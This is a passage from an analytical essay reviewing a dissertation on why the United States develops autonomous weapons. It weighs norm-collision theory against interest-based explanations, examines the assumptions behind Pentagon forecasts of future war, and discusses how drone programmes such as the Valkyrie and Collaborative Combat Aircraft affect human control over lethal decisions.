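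He also examined only one country's military thinking in depth. This suited his aim of understanding how Americans imagine future war, but it prevents him from comparing the United States with a country that faces similar threats and whose officers feel no such duty. That comparison would have been a much better test.

### Whether the norms really collide

Sherman takes his definition of norm collision from *Activating norm collisions* (Gholiagha, Holzscheiter and Liese, 2020). A collision exists where "actors claim that two or more norms provide conflicting or incompatible expectations" about how to behave in a specific situation. To identify one, a researcher has to find an actor who invokes both norms, holds that both apply to the case and objects that they are incompatible. The collision is *dormant* if only one actor complains, and becomes *open* when at least one other actor takes up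 the complaint.

The main example is coca-leaf chewing. When states negotiated a drug treaty in 1961, Bolivia and Peru objected to an immediate ban on the practice, which was long established among their people. The other states did not take up the objection, but the treaty gave countries 25 years to phase chewing out. The collision became open after Bolivia proposed in 2009 to lift the ban because it violated indigenous rights. A UN forum on indigenous issues agreed that the ban was inconsistent with those rights, and 18 Latin American and Caribbean states supported the proposal. The amendment failed after the United States and others objected, so Bolivia left the treaty and rejoined in 2013 with an exemption for coca chewing.

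Bolivia claimed outright that one norm prohibited what another protected. American officials, by contrast, have claimed that the country can develop autonomous weapons and still uphold human judgement. The commission on AI, for instance, thought existing procedures were more than adequate for this. Campaigners say that the weapons violate human control, but they do not accept that anyone has a duty to build them, so they invoke only one norm.

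The commission came closest to describing a collision when it judged that military need outweighed ethical concerns. But judging that a benefit outweighs a risk is different from saying that two duties conflict. Senior officers with reservations about these weapons are a more promising source of evidence. An officer who said that his duty to defend the country required a weapon he also had a duty not to build would meet the test, and the collision would become open if a colleague agreed. Without such statements, Sherman himself makes the clearest claim that the norms are incompatible.

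That is awkward, because Gholiagha and colleagues devised their definition partly because they were uncomfortable with scholars who treat norms as given. Sherman could plausibly answer that officials deny the conflict because admitting it would embarrass them. But if both admissions and denials count as evidence of a collision, nothing could count as evidence against one.

He could also choose a looser definition. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should we call a lawyer?* (2015) proposed linking norm conflicts to political contestation, arguing that legal definitions miss what scholars of international relations want to study. The CCW talks involve plenty of political contestation, but much of it is about a single norm, because governments that endorse human control disagree about what it requires. That disagreement could produce a deadlock even if no second norm were involved.

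Sherman's wording of the innovation norm creates another difficulty. His general version requires professionals to seek technological advantages, but in this case he turns it into a duty to develop autonomous weapons. The human control norm forbids weapons whose lethal effects escape human control. If all autonomous weapons escape human control, as some people think, the two norms contradict each other by definition, and no evidence about what officials said or did could show otherwise. The explanation also becomes circular, since it amounts to saying that Americans develop autonomous weapons because they believe they should.

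The general version of the duty to innovate avoids this problem. An engineer could satisfy it by making remotely piloted drones harder to jam, or by building better sensors. It would conflict with human control only if planners believed that nothing except autonomy could preserve their lead. That makes the explanation more informative, but it also makes it depend more on the planners' forecast than on the norm. If officials stopped expecting the next war to require autonomy, they could keep both norms and stop building the weapons.

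### Explanations without a second norm

Sherman considers five rival explanations and rejects them all as incomplete. Most are stronger than he acknowledges, at least as partial explanations.

Technology might have a momentum of its own. Commercial companies improve cameras, navigation and image recognition for civilian customers, which makes an autonomous weapon easier to assemble whatever defence ministries intend. Sherman replies that nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and GPS all took enormous deliberate efforts, so people must have chosen to pay for them. He is right that someone has to fund a technology. But governments have a smaller decision to make when most of the parts already exist, and only policy keeps some American weapons from operating with full autonomy. Momentum helps to explain why so many governments are in a position to take the last step to autonomous weapons, though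 it does not explain why they would take it.

Profit could explain the spending. Arms companies earn more from complex weapons, and they have close ties with Congress, senior officers, universities and the think tanks that write about future war. A related explanation is a military culture that prizes masculinity and exotic weapons. Sherman answers that companies are wary of investing in technology that may never win a contract, and would take less risk by selling more of what they already make. This reply has weakened as the Pentagon's requests for autonomous systems have grown into tens of billions of dollars, because the government now carries more of the risk. His better point is that these theories explain high military spending in general, since a company can also make a good profit from fighter jets with pilots.

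A more specific explanation is that the army, navy and air force compete for money, and ambitious officers can build careers on new weapons. Sherman objects that several countries with different institutions are developing autonomous weapons at the same time, which suggests a common cause outside any one of them. He also thinks these theories take competition between states for granted. However, a theory of bureaucratic interest would predict the new offices that he describes as spreading the American picture of future war. A frightening picture of the future would have helped their staff defend their budgets.

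Powerful states may have obstructed the human control norm. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a government that wants to keep its options open can block a treaty without persuading the others. Scholars call such opponents of new norms "antipreneurs". Campaigners may have made obstruction easier. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Sherman cites, argued that campaigners should put human dignity first, because a campaign centred on civilian casualties invites the reply that autonomous weapons will be more precise. Obstruction helps to explain why there is no ban but, as Sherman also objects, it does not explain why a government would want to obstruct one. That requires a theory about motives. Sherman also rejects Bode and Huelss's view that practice with the weapons shapes the norms, because he thinks it attributes to technology too much power over people.

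The remaining rival explanation, power-seeking, is the most serious. No world government protects states from each other, and no state can be sure what its neighbours intend. Autonomy offers speed and resistance to jamming, which appeal to any state that may have to fight a capable opponent. This explanation fits the early developers well, since all of them are major military powers or have dangerous neighbours. It also fits the remark by senior American officials that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Officials who felt a duty to innovate whatever competitors did would have had less reason to add that condition.

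Sherman's first objection is that some great powers have preferred large numbers of simple, reliable weapons to advanced ones. This shows that countries can seek power in different ways, but not that they choose advanced technology out of duty. A country with high wages and fewer soldiers than its main rival has a practical reason to prefer machines.

Japan is his best example. He reports that both the Japanese public and the government generally oppose killer robots, even though the country has an ageing population, an advanced robotics industry and a threatening neighbour in China. If national interest alone decided the matter, Japan should be among the leaders in developing such weapons.

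The obvious reply is that Japan has an American ally to help defend it, so it can avoid the cost and controversy of developing such weapons itself. This is consistent with another part of Sherman's dissertation, where he mentions Japan as a country that deals with uncertainty through international institutions and security arrangements with other states. Japan is also a problem for his own theory, because if advanced armed forces everywhere share the innovation norm, Japanese officers should feel it too, and he would need to explain what outweighs it. The studies he cites on Japan's position date from 2019, so the position may have changed.

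He also argues that states have given up weapons they could have had. The neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, was feasible by the late 1950s. When the Reagan administration tried to deploy it in Western Europe in the early 1980s, protests in the countries that would have hosted it defeated the plan. This is good evidence that moral opposition can affect military policy. But the American government had already developed the weapon, and even a purely self-interested government would have reason to avoid a quarrel with its allies.

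The ban on blinding lasers supports Sherman's argument better, because states agreed to it before the weapons had spread. Someone who explains weapons development by national interest could reply that the ban proves nothing about norms if armed forces expected the lasers to be of little use. Sherman himself criticises other scholars for discussing which weapons can be regulated without considering how much soldiers value them. His examples show that norms sometimes matter, but they are consistent with the view that norms seldom stop a powerful state from developing a weapon it considers important.

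### How to tell duty from interest

The two explanations are hard to separate because the innovation norm is a duty to seek advantage. An officer who feels obliged to develop a weapon will usually make the same decision as one who expects the weapon to help win a war. Sherman does not deny that interests matter, but wants to explain where officials get their idea of the national interest. As with the Swiss robots, the useful evidence comes from cases where duty and expected advantage would lead to different decisions.

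One such situation would arise if a programme lost its purpose, for example because tests showed that autonomous drones performed no better than well-protected remotely piloted ones, or because reliable intelligence showed that China had abandoned its own programme. Officials who cared only about advantage would cut the programme or at least slow it down, while those who felt bound to prepare for any possible enemy would be more likely to look for a new reason to continue. Bureaucrats protecting their budgets would do so too, so it would help to know whether people with nothing to gain from the programme also defended it.

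Blame would help distinguish a shared norm from a calculation of national interest. If an officer recommended against an autonomous weapon because it was too expensive, colleagues concerned with national interest might say he had miscalculated. Colleagues who shared a norm of continued innovation would say he had let his country down, perhaps even after his calculation proved correct. Performance reviews, internal letters and interviews with retired officials could show which reaction is more common. Private records are especially valuable because they were not written for the public.

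In Sherman's first phase of the American programme, people promoted autonomous weapons for vague reasons, and they concentrated on China only later. This could mean that they felt a general duty to innovate before they had a particular enemy in mind, or equally that they had programmes in need of a justification. Records of when each programme was funded, and of what its supporters told the people who approved it, would help to decide between these readings.

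Comparing countries would be a stronger test. Researchers could look for states with similar threats, wealth, technology and alliances, but different ideas about what an officer owes the country. If they all developed autonomous weapons to a similar extent, the sense of duty would seem to make little difference. If development varied with officers' ideas of duty, that would support Sherman's argument much more strongly than the American texts can.

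A credible offer of mutual restraint would be the most direct test of whether American officials act from national interest or from a duty to innovate. If China accepted inspections good enough to detect cheating, a government acting from interest would have to consider the offer seriously, since it could avoid an expensive race without falling behind. Officials who felt a duty to innovate might still refuse because some other enemy could appear later. A refusal would not show which motive was at work, however, because a country that expected to win the race would also have a selfish reason to decline. Acceptance would be easier to interpret, since it would show that officials could set aside any duty they felt to keep innovating once their rival was bound by the same rule.

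## Whether the assumptions about future war are sound

Officials who want autonomous weapons need a forecast as well as a motive. Whether they act from duty or from national interest, they must believe that the next war will require such weapons. The American forecast rests on six assumptions:

- The United States faces a long rivalry with other great powers.
- Its lead in military technology is shrinking.
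- Enemies will jam the radio links between weapons and their operators.
- Combat will become too fast for people to make the decisions.
- Rivals will not hold back from autonomous weapons on ethical grounds.
- Better technology decides wars.

The assumptions about jamming and speed matter most, because they are the main reasons to prefer autonomous weapons to alternatives such as better missiles or submarines. A planner who doubted both could accept the other four and still want a person to choose every target.

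### How the forecast developed

Sherman followed the American discussion through 1,050 documents from 2008 to 2021 and found that the six assumptions appeared at different times. In the first phase he identifies, which lasted until 2014, officials and analysts did not agree on an enemy. Think tanks worried vaguely about states that might soon match American power. Many documents gave terrorism as a reason for autonomous weapons without explaining how the weapons would help against terrorists. Some treated technological progress as the threat and recommended more of it as the answer, which Sherman calls a tautology.

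The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed aircraft, shows that autonomy could come before any forecast of future war that required it. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, first planned it as a remotely piloted drone. The Air Force and the Navy worried about keeping a radio link to it, so DARPA made it fly itself, with little public explanation of which enemy it was meant to counter. At this stage the lost link was an engineering problem, and DARPA solved it by automating flight, which is very different from automating the choice of targets.

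A 2011 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, already contained much of the later forecast. It concentrated almost entirely on China and treated ethical concerns as a weakness Americans would be inflicting on themselves. Few later documents cited it. By contrast, officers at American military colleges around the same time warned that autonomous weapons would damage military professionalism, and some wanted to limit the weapons' attacks to equipment and unoccupied vehicles.

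China and Russia became the enemies the Pentagon had lacked when China built artificial islands in the South China Sea and Russia seized Crimea. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, named after two Cold War efforts to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces with better technology. His priorities were robotics, autonomous systems, miniature electronics, big data and advanced manufacturing. His deputy, Bob Work, promoted the strategy at many public events and made autonomy its main focus.

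Planners now had in mind a war against China or Russia, which were acquiring radars, air defences and long-range missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft too far away to defend allies. The Pentagon calls this problem "anti-access/area denial". Across the long distances of the Pacific, and under jamming, an uncrewed aircraft might not receive instructions. Sherman cautions that this picture relied on unproven weapons, some still in development, and on guesses about how China and Russia meant to use them.

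The assumption about speed conflicted with the promise of human control from the start. Supporters promised weapons that would react faster than any human operator, but Ash Carter, who became defence secretary in 2015, insisted that there would always be a person in the loop. Sherman points out that a weapon loses much of its speed advantage if it has to wait for a person. General Paul Selva of the Air Force spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning that American officials saw the ethical dangers of full autonomy but expected authoritarian rivals to ignore them.

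Sherman thinks the Third Offset then lost focus. The Trump administration dropped the name in 2017, and its first defence secretary, Jim Mattis, initially cared more about training and personnel. People across the defence establishment kept adding technologies to the list, including lasers, hypersonic missiles, quantum computing, 5G, biotechnology and nanotechnology. With so many priorities, the Pentagon did not commit firmly to any.

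Planners had also grouped two different problems together. In Ukraine, Russia had combined troops with disinformation, cyberattacks and sabotage, and countering this required intelligence, cyber defences and better ground forces in Europe. A war with China would be fought over great distances at sea and in the air, which favoured autonomy and hypersonic missiles. The word "offset" was misleading too, because China and Russia were developing the same types of weapons as the United States, which was mostly trying to keep pace. Even if superior technology had made up for Soviet numbers in the past, that would be weak evidence about a contest in which both sides were pursuing the same technology.

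In early 2018 Defence Secretary Mattis published a new *National Defense Strategy*, which sets out the Pentagon's part in the president's security policy. It described a long-term competition with China and Russia in which the United States was dangerously behind, and it made autonomy and AI priorities for development. Sherman calls it the first high-level strategy to explicitly direct the department to develop autonomous weapons. That is a strong reading, because autonomy also includes self-driving supply vehicles and aircraft that fly themselves while a person picks the targets.

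The strategy also made "lethality" a Pentagon watchword. Planners had once hoped to manage the battlefield through information networks, but now they pictured one where neither side could hide and each could slaughter the other. According to Sherman, they left open how autonomous weapons would comply with the law of war in such conditions.

Over the next three years, China became the main rival, Russia received less attention, and the discussion widened from autonomous weapons to AI in general. Officials and analysts talked of a new "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. By 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI published its final report, all six assumptions were in place.

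Assumptions about future war also affected the design of weapons. The XQ-58A Valkyrie is a drone that the Air Force introduced in 2019 to accompany fighter jets under a pilot's command. Because the Air Force expected jamming, its researchers kept adding software that let the drone do more without the pilot.

### The forecast in 2026

The second Trump administration published its own *National Defense Strategy* on 23 January 2026, giving less prominence to rivalry with China. OSW's *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, explains that the Pentagon's first priority is now the security of the United States and the Western Hemisphere. Its second is a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, with the stated aim of avoiding a direct confrontation with China. It also wants allies to take over responsibility for their own regions quickly.

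The tone of US defense strategy has changed too. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) quotes the aim of deterring China "through strength, not confrontation". The strategy also puts more weight on production, which is quite different from the idea of an offset. According to The Daily Wire, an American conservative news site, it calls for the country to "return to being the world's premier arsenal", able to produce weapons rapidly and at scale.

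These changes may be smaller than they look. The United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* finds considerable continuity with the 2018 and 2022 strategies, alongside notable breaks. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* points out that the full version is classified and the public summary is limited in scope and detail, so the Pentagon's private forecast of a war with China could be as alarming as before.

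The assumption about speed has become more prominent in both the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine and Hegseth's reasons for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials have softened their public language about the main rival while asking for far more money for the weapons that the rivalry was supposed to justify.

This might mean that the programme no longer depends on its original reason, or that the government is using conciliatory language while arming heavily as part of the same policy, as "through strength" implies. The classified strategy would be better evidence than the speeches or the summary.

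### China and the European Union

Agreement from other governments would strengthen the forecast if they had reached it independently, but would add little if they had copied it from the United States. A government might also hold similar views because it was worried about American weapons.

Much of China's military thinking is a reaction to the United States. According to Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* (2020), China learned from the 1991 Gulf War how far its forces had fallen behind. The Chinese armed forces later invested in precision weapons, air defences and especially missiles, and made clear that these were meant to counter American support for Taiwan. They were reacting to what American forces had done in a war, which is a sounder basis for planning than a prediction.

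Chinese strategists chose their weapons partly through their own reasoning. They use the term *shashoujian*, roughly a "trump card", for concentrating on whatever an enemy fears most. This makes sense for a weaker power that cannot match the United States in everything. It differs from the American aim of staying ahead of every possible enemy, and it leads to autonomous weapons only if those are what the Americans fear.

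China's plans for AI look more like imitation, but China also had another reason to act. In 2017 its government published a national plan that called for a "first-mover advantage" in AI, much as American officials talked about keeping their lead. A year earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and about 280 million people in China watched. Some writers call this China's Sputnik moment. AlphaGo was a commercial achievement, so it might have led to a similar plan even if the Pentagon had never announced the Third Offset.

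China's statements at the CCW are weak evidence about whether it would hold back. In 2018 its delegation listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that the weapon cannot be switched off once it has started and that it can develop in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to it would barely restrict China.

Germany also defined autonomous weapons very narrowly that year, requiring that they be able to develop self-awareness. Bareis (2025), in *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, criticises this definition and attributes such definitions partly to a poor understanding of AI and partly to national interests.

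Sherman found that Chinese and Russian policy documents express ethical concerns similar to those in American ones. This counts against the claim that the two countries have no moral qualms. But it does not show that they would keep their weapons under human control in a war they were losing, and nobody can be sure that the United States would either.

The European Union is a useful comparison because it has no army of its own and is not competing to be the leading military power. Its first defence strategy, from March 2022, described AI, quantum computing and other technologies as essential for "the future battlefield". *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence*, an article in the journal *Geopolitics*, shows that the EU and NATO both speak of "emerging and disruptive technologies" that are about to change war. "Disruptive" is also a favourite term in Silicon Valley, and the Europeans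 do seem to have borrowed it from there.

They also have their own reasons, such as economic growth and the wish to depend less on others for defence and digital technology. The European Defence Fund has €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, of which the EU reserves 4 to 8 per cent for disruptive technologies. That is €320 million to €640 million over seven years, which is tiny compared with the American budget request for autonomous systems. The fund predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it cannot be a reaction to that war. Germany announced its €100 billion special fund for the armed forces soon after the invasion, clearly in response to it.

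European arguments are mostly for new technology in general. They reflect the same fear of falling behind as the American arguments, but that fear alone would not require weapons that choose their own targets. Neither China nor the EU therefore provides much independent support for the American forecast as a whole. The Chinese example does support one part of it, since the United States faces a capable rival that has designed its forces to keep American ships and aircraft away.

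### How well people predict new weapons

Forecasts of military technology have often been wrong, overestimating some weapons and underestimating others. In the 1980s American officials planned directed-energy weapons in space to destroy ballistic missiles, but four decades later such weapons remain speculative. More recently, scholars predicted a revolution in cyberwarfare and a spread of nuclear weapons through 3-D printing, neither of which has happened. British commanders in the First World War, by contrast, were slow to understand how much machine guns would strengthen trench defences.

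Regens and colleagues examined the record since 1914 and concluded that *transformative* technologies, which quickly make earlier ways of fighting obsolete, are rare. They distinguish these from *disruptive* technologies, which upset an enemy for a time without replacing the existing way of war. They count the aircraft, tanks, submarines and radios of the First World War as transformative when taken together. Most new weapons of the Second World War improved on existing ones, although radar, nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and early computers were exceptions.

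Even a devastating new way of fighting might not win a war. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 had enormous initial success but ended in failure. Attackers may tend to underestimate an enemy's ability to recover if it has enough time.

Their study is a short historical survey and gives no rule for deciding how much change makes a technology transformative. A planner could also accept their conclusion and still support innovation, because missing a rare transformation might be disastrous. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason. But insurance is worth buying only at a reasonable price, and a rare danger is a poor reason to pay for every technology that somebody calls revolutionary.

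More recently, Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026) compared expectations of four Russian weapons with what happened when Russia first used them in Ukraine.

| Weapon | Expectations before use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile launched from aircraft | Defences could not stop it | Ukraine reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept it |
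| Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile | Even harder to stop than the Kinzhal | Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile | Few people expected Russia to use such a missile | The first strike reportedly did limited damage |
| UMPK, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a glide bomb | Old technology that would make little difference | It helped Russian forces advance and proved very hard to intercept |

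Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to their target. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said there was no defence against them. On 4 May 2023 Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile, with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor from the late 1990s. Twelve days later it shot down six more.

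The UMPK, by contrast, turned out to be one of the most effective weapons of the war, although some observers took its first use in early 2023 as a sign that Russia was running out of better weapons. The kit adds folding wings and satellite guidance to bombs that Russia already had in storage, so that an aircraft can release them about 70 kilometres from the target. Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025.

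Tracy argues that people soon saw all four weapons as normal. Those who had feared a revolution in warfare came to expect less change, and those who had dismissed the glide bomb began to take it seriously. He thinks analysts should usually expect a new weapon to become part of the existing way of fighting.

He chose his cases well, because he started from a category, long-range precision weapons that Russia first used in this war, and did not pick famous disappointments. But there are only four cases, all from one country and one war, and much of his evidence is about how officials and experts talked. A weapon can seem normal and still be extremely dangerous. Most of the Tsirkons, for example, got through. He also excludes small drones, though he mentions elsewhere that analysts had failed to anticipate how effective they would be.

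None of the four weapons tests the assumptions about jamming and speed, so the study cannot show that autonomous weapons will disappoint. It mainly weakens the assumption that better technology decides wars. It also suggests that if experts cannot tell in advance which weapons will work, a government should invest in a range of weapons and pay attention to cheap improvements to old equipment. The UMPK is an innovation of this kind, and its developers did not need to predict what war would be like in 2040 to come up with it.

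The assumption that communications will be jammed is the better supported of the two that point towards autonomy, since both armies in Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones. But jamming is only a reason for a weapon to be able to operate without a link some of the time. A drone that loses contact can fly home, or continue to a target that a person has already chosen.

The claim about speed is true of some tasks and doubtful for others. It justifies last-ditch defences like the Phalanx much better than it justifies weapons that search a wide area for targets, because a munition that can search for hours does not need to attack before a person can look at its target.

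Bad forecasts can also be dangerous. Tracy cites Marina Favaro and Heather Williams, who attribute Russia's decision to invade Ukraine partly to overconfidence in its own technology. He thinks that governments should become less overconfident and less afraid once they see how new weapons perform, which might reduce the risk of escalation. Governments will probably not see how autonomous weapons perform until countries have built and used many more of them.

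### Whether there is an arms race

Two countries are in an arms race only if each is buying weapons at least partly because the other is. They could instead be buying similar weapons only because both are responding to the same progress in commercial AI, in which case neither would slow down if the other stopped.

Governments do talk about a race. Bareis compared AI strategies and position papers from the United States, China, France and Germany. He argues that governments that proclaim a race also put large resources behind it, and so help to create the future they describe. They then present AI as an unstoppable force to which everyone must adapt. *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence* argues similarly, but more cautiously, that claiming a technology is disruptive can help to make it so, but does not always.

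This mechanism is plausible, because a minister who announces a race will find it hard to refuse money to those competing in it. But Bareis interprets documents, and the fact that governments use the same language does not show that one government's programme caused another's.

There is better evidence that the United States reacts to its competitors than that China does. Senior American officials have themselves said that they may have to match their competitors. China has certainly reacted to American military power in general, but it is less clear that it would build fewer autonomous weapons if the Pentagon built fewer, because it also has commercial progress and its own plans for Taiwan to consider. Sherman, too, denies that other countries simply waited for American policy and then copied it.

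### What a rival's reaction changes

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A country is deciding whether to develop autonomous weapons, which a rival may also build. If only the rival builds them, the country loses 100. If both build them, it loses 40. The programme costs 5, and if the rival does not build the weapons, the country loses nothing else.

Suppose the rival will build them with probability 0.2 whatever the country does. Abstaining then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Developing them has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 + 5 = 13, so the country should develop them.

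Suppose the programme alarms the rival and raises the probability to 0.6. The expected loss from abstaining is still 20, because there is no programme to alarm the rival. The expected loss from developing is now 0.6 × 40 + 5 = 29, so the country should abstain. The two choices are equally good if the programme raises the probability to 0.375, since 0.375 × 40 + 5 = 20.

Two planners could therefore agree about how terrible it would be to face these weapons unarmed, and about what the programme would cost, but still give opposite advice because one thinks the rival has already decided what to do and the other thinks its decision depends on what the country does. Planners need to consider whether their country's choice will affect the rival's, as well as how bad it would be to fall behind.

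With these figures, the rival's reaction can change which choice is better only if the probability that it would build the weapons even without the programme is between about 0.08 and 0.45. Above that range, developing is better even if the programme makes the rival certain to build them. Below it, abstaining is better even if the rival does not react at all.

This favours the planners when a rival is already developing the weapon. China is developing autonomous weapons, so a probability of 0.2 would be far too low for some kinds. It could be reasonable for weapons that neither country has committed to, such as large swarms that hunt people. The question is therefore more useful when officials ask it about one type of weapon at a time.

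The other numbers depend on assumptions too. If technology is less decisive than planners expect, the loss from facing the rival's weapons unarmed might be 60 instead of 100. The expected loss would then be 12 from abstaining and 13 from developing, so abstaining would be slightly better even if the rival did not react. But a strong programme might also persuade the rival that it could not gain an advantage, and so make it less likely to build its weapons. The example also leaves out the harm that the country's own weapons might do by attacking the wrong people or starting a fight by mistake. Including this harm would make developing them less attractive.

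Some evidence could narrow the disagreement about the rival's reaction. Researchers could check whether Chinese spending on a type of weapon rises after an American programme for it becomes public, and by more than progress in commercial AI would explain. They could compare programmes the Pentagon publicised, such as the Third Offset, with ones it kept secret, since a rival can react only to what it knows. They could also study cancelled programmes. If the United States gave up a weapon and China kept developing it as before, the American programme was probably not the reason for the Chinese one.

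Chinese records of why officials approved particular weapons would be the best evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see many of them. American intelligence agencies may have some idea of what the records contain. Officials who propose a new autonomous weapon could at least be required to state how they expect rivals to respond and what they base this on.

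## Whether continual innovation weakens human control in practice

A planner could be right about jamming and speed and still keep a person in charge of every attack. Whether that person stays in charge depends on what engineers build and how crews use it. Human control can weaken even if nobody decides to remove the person. Software could take over flying, then searching for targets, then choosing between them, until the operator only presses a button. But innovation can also give the operator a clearer picture of the target or a radio link that is harder to jam.

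### From a forecast to a weapon

Sherman lists a sample of 22 organisations that the Pentagon, the armed services and Congress set up between 2012 and 2021 to promote military innovation. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology, and the Army Rapid Capabilities Office exists to get equipment to soldiers faster. Many of the smaller organisations, such as AFWERX and SOFTWERX, copy Silicon Valley's start-up programmes. Sherman suggests that the new offices' most important function may be to award contracts quickly, because officials considered the ordinary purchasing system too slow.

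Fast contracting does not in itself reduce human control, since the military can use it to buy better radios as well as targeting software. Sherman acknowledges that most of the start-up projects were too small to transform warfare. One of the larger offices, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, even had the task of developing shared ethical standards for AI. The offices affect control mainly by telling industry to expect enemies to jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Companies that want a contract then have to offer machines that keep working when the link fails.

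The XQ-58A Valkyrie is Sherman's clearest example. A pilot in a fighter such as the F-35 would command several of these drones, which would extend the range of the pilot's attacks and act as decoys. To cope with jamming, the Air Force added software that came from the Skyborg programme and first flew in 2021. Sherman concludes that the Valkyrie was close to being a fully autonomous weapon, one capable of lethal strikes beyond human control.

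This conclusion goes further than his evidence, because he does not say that the new functions included choosing targets. A drone that flies home by itself does not threaten human control. But the pressure to automate that he describes is real. Jamming can disable any function that depends on the pilot, so engineers who must make a drone work without a link have a reason to automate everything, and they will leave out the attack only if somebody tells them to.

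The Navy faced the same problem in the open ocean, where direct communication links are limited. Bode and Huelss describe the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship for tracking submarines, which was still under remote control when it entered service in late 2016. Progress in autonomy then led the Navy to consider having it fire weapons and launch electronic attacks, which a review of the original design would not have covered.

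The Perdix test of 2016 was an early step towards controlling drones as a group. The Pentagon credited the 103 drones with "collective decision-making" and with repairing their own formation. The missions were simulated, so the test did not show that a swarm could choose whom to attack. Even so, it illustrated why swarms make human control harder. One person cannot steer 103 drones, so a person has to make decisions for the whole group while software works out what each drone does.

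In December 2016, the Navy described an exercise that came closer to target selection. A group of uncrewed boats patrolled an area of open water. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats' software chose which boat should approach and then classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious. Under such an arrangement, a person could still make every decision to fire, but the software would already have classified the vessel as suspicious.

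### What the software does in 2026

The Air Force's main programme of this kind is now the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a family of jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them fired a missile for the first time, launching an inert one at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. Software from Anduril, the drone's maker, searched for the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* explains that a person on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile.

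So the software did almost everything except decide to attack. The Air Force promises that this will not change, saying in DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous attacks if senior officials approve the weapon, so New Atlas is wrong to attribute this restriction to a standard American protocol that forbids autonomous release. The promise applies only to this programme, and the Air Force could ask for permission to drop it.

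In the same statement General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that software carries out the steps of one attack after a person has approved it, as in July. It could also mean that a pilot sets an area and a type of target in advance and the software attacks whatever fits. The second use would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon under the American definition. White's wording does not rule out that use, although the Air Force's promise does.

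The test was also easy for the operator. Because the target was digital, it could not turn out to be an airliner, and the published accounts do not mention any jamming. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the operator could have recognised a mistake, or what the drone would do if it lost the link just before the order to fire.

The programme is moving quickly. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June, before either of the two competing designs had fired a missile. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the second design, from General Atomics, did not fire one until late 2026, again at a digital target. Three companies are still competing to supply the software that will fly the missions. The Air Force wants to choose one main supplier by summer 2027, according to *ВВС США заключили производственные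 контракты по программе БАК CCA*, a Russian trade report from ЦАМТО.

The Air Force is therefore buying the aircraft before choosing the software that will determine how much the pilot does. This lets it replace bad software without replacing the aircraft, but an update could also reduce the human role without changing the aircraft's appearance. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that many existing weapons could arguably be made more autonomous with just a software update.

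Fielding more autonomous aircraft could reduce human control even if the rule about firing never changes. The Air Force wants at least 500 in service by 2032, according to the investment site Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). Colonel John Cummings, who heads Air Combat Command's division for such aircraft, told Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that this programme and the planned replacement for the MQ-9 Reaper share the aim of "using autonomy to reduce the number of humans on the loop".

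If each aircraft needs a decision from its supervisor every four minutes, a person who supervises two aircraft has an average of two minutes for each decision. With 12 aircraft, this falls to 20 seconds. The supervisor would still approve every attack, but would have much less time to notice that something was wrong. However, fewer people could supervise the same aircraft safely if most of the decisions they gave up were about routes and fuel.

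The Valkyrie has developed differently from what Sherman expected. It is now called the MQ-58 and costs $6 million to $8 million, excluding some mission equipment (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). In April 2026 a Marine Corps version flew with several F-35s and tested a data link for controlling it from beyond the operator's line of sight. The aircraft then returned to its recovery point autonomously. This account, from the manufacturer Kratos in *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight Command and Control in Flight at U.S. Navy* (2026), does not establish how well the link would withstand enemy jamming. But it shows that the same fear of losing contact can lead engineers to improve the link as well as to do without it.

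Less is known about the Pentagon's plans for very large numbers of cheap drones. The size of the budget request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group indicates how ambitious the plans are, but not how the drones will select targets. If the Pentagon buys drones much faster than it trains pilots, each person will have to command more of them.

### Guidance in the last seconds in Ukraine

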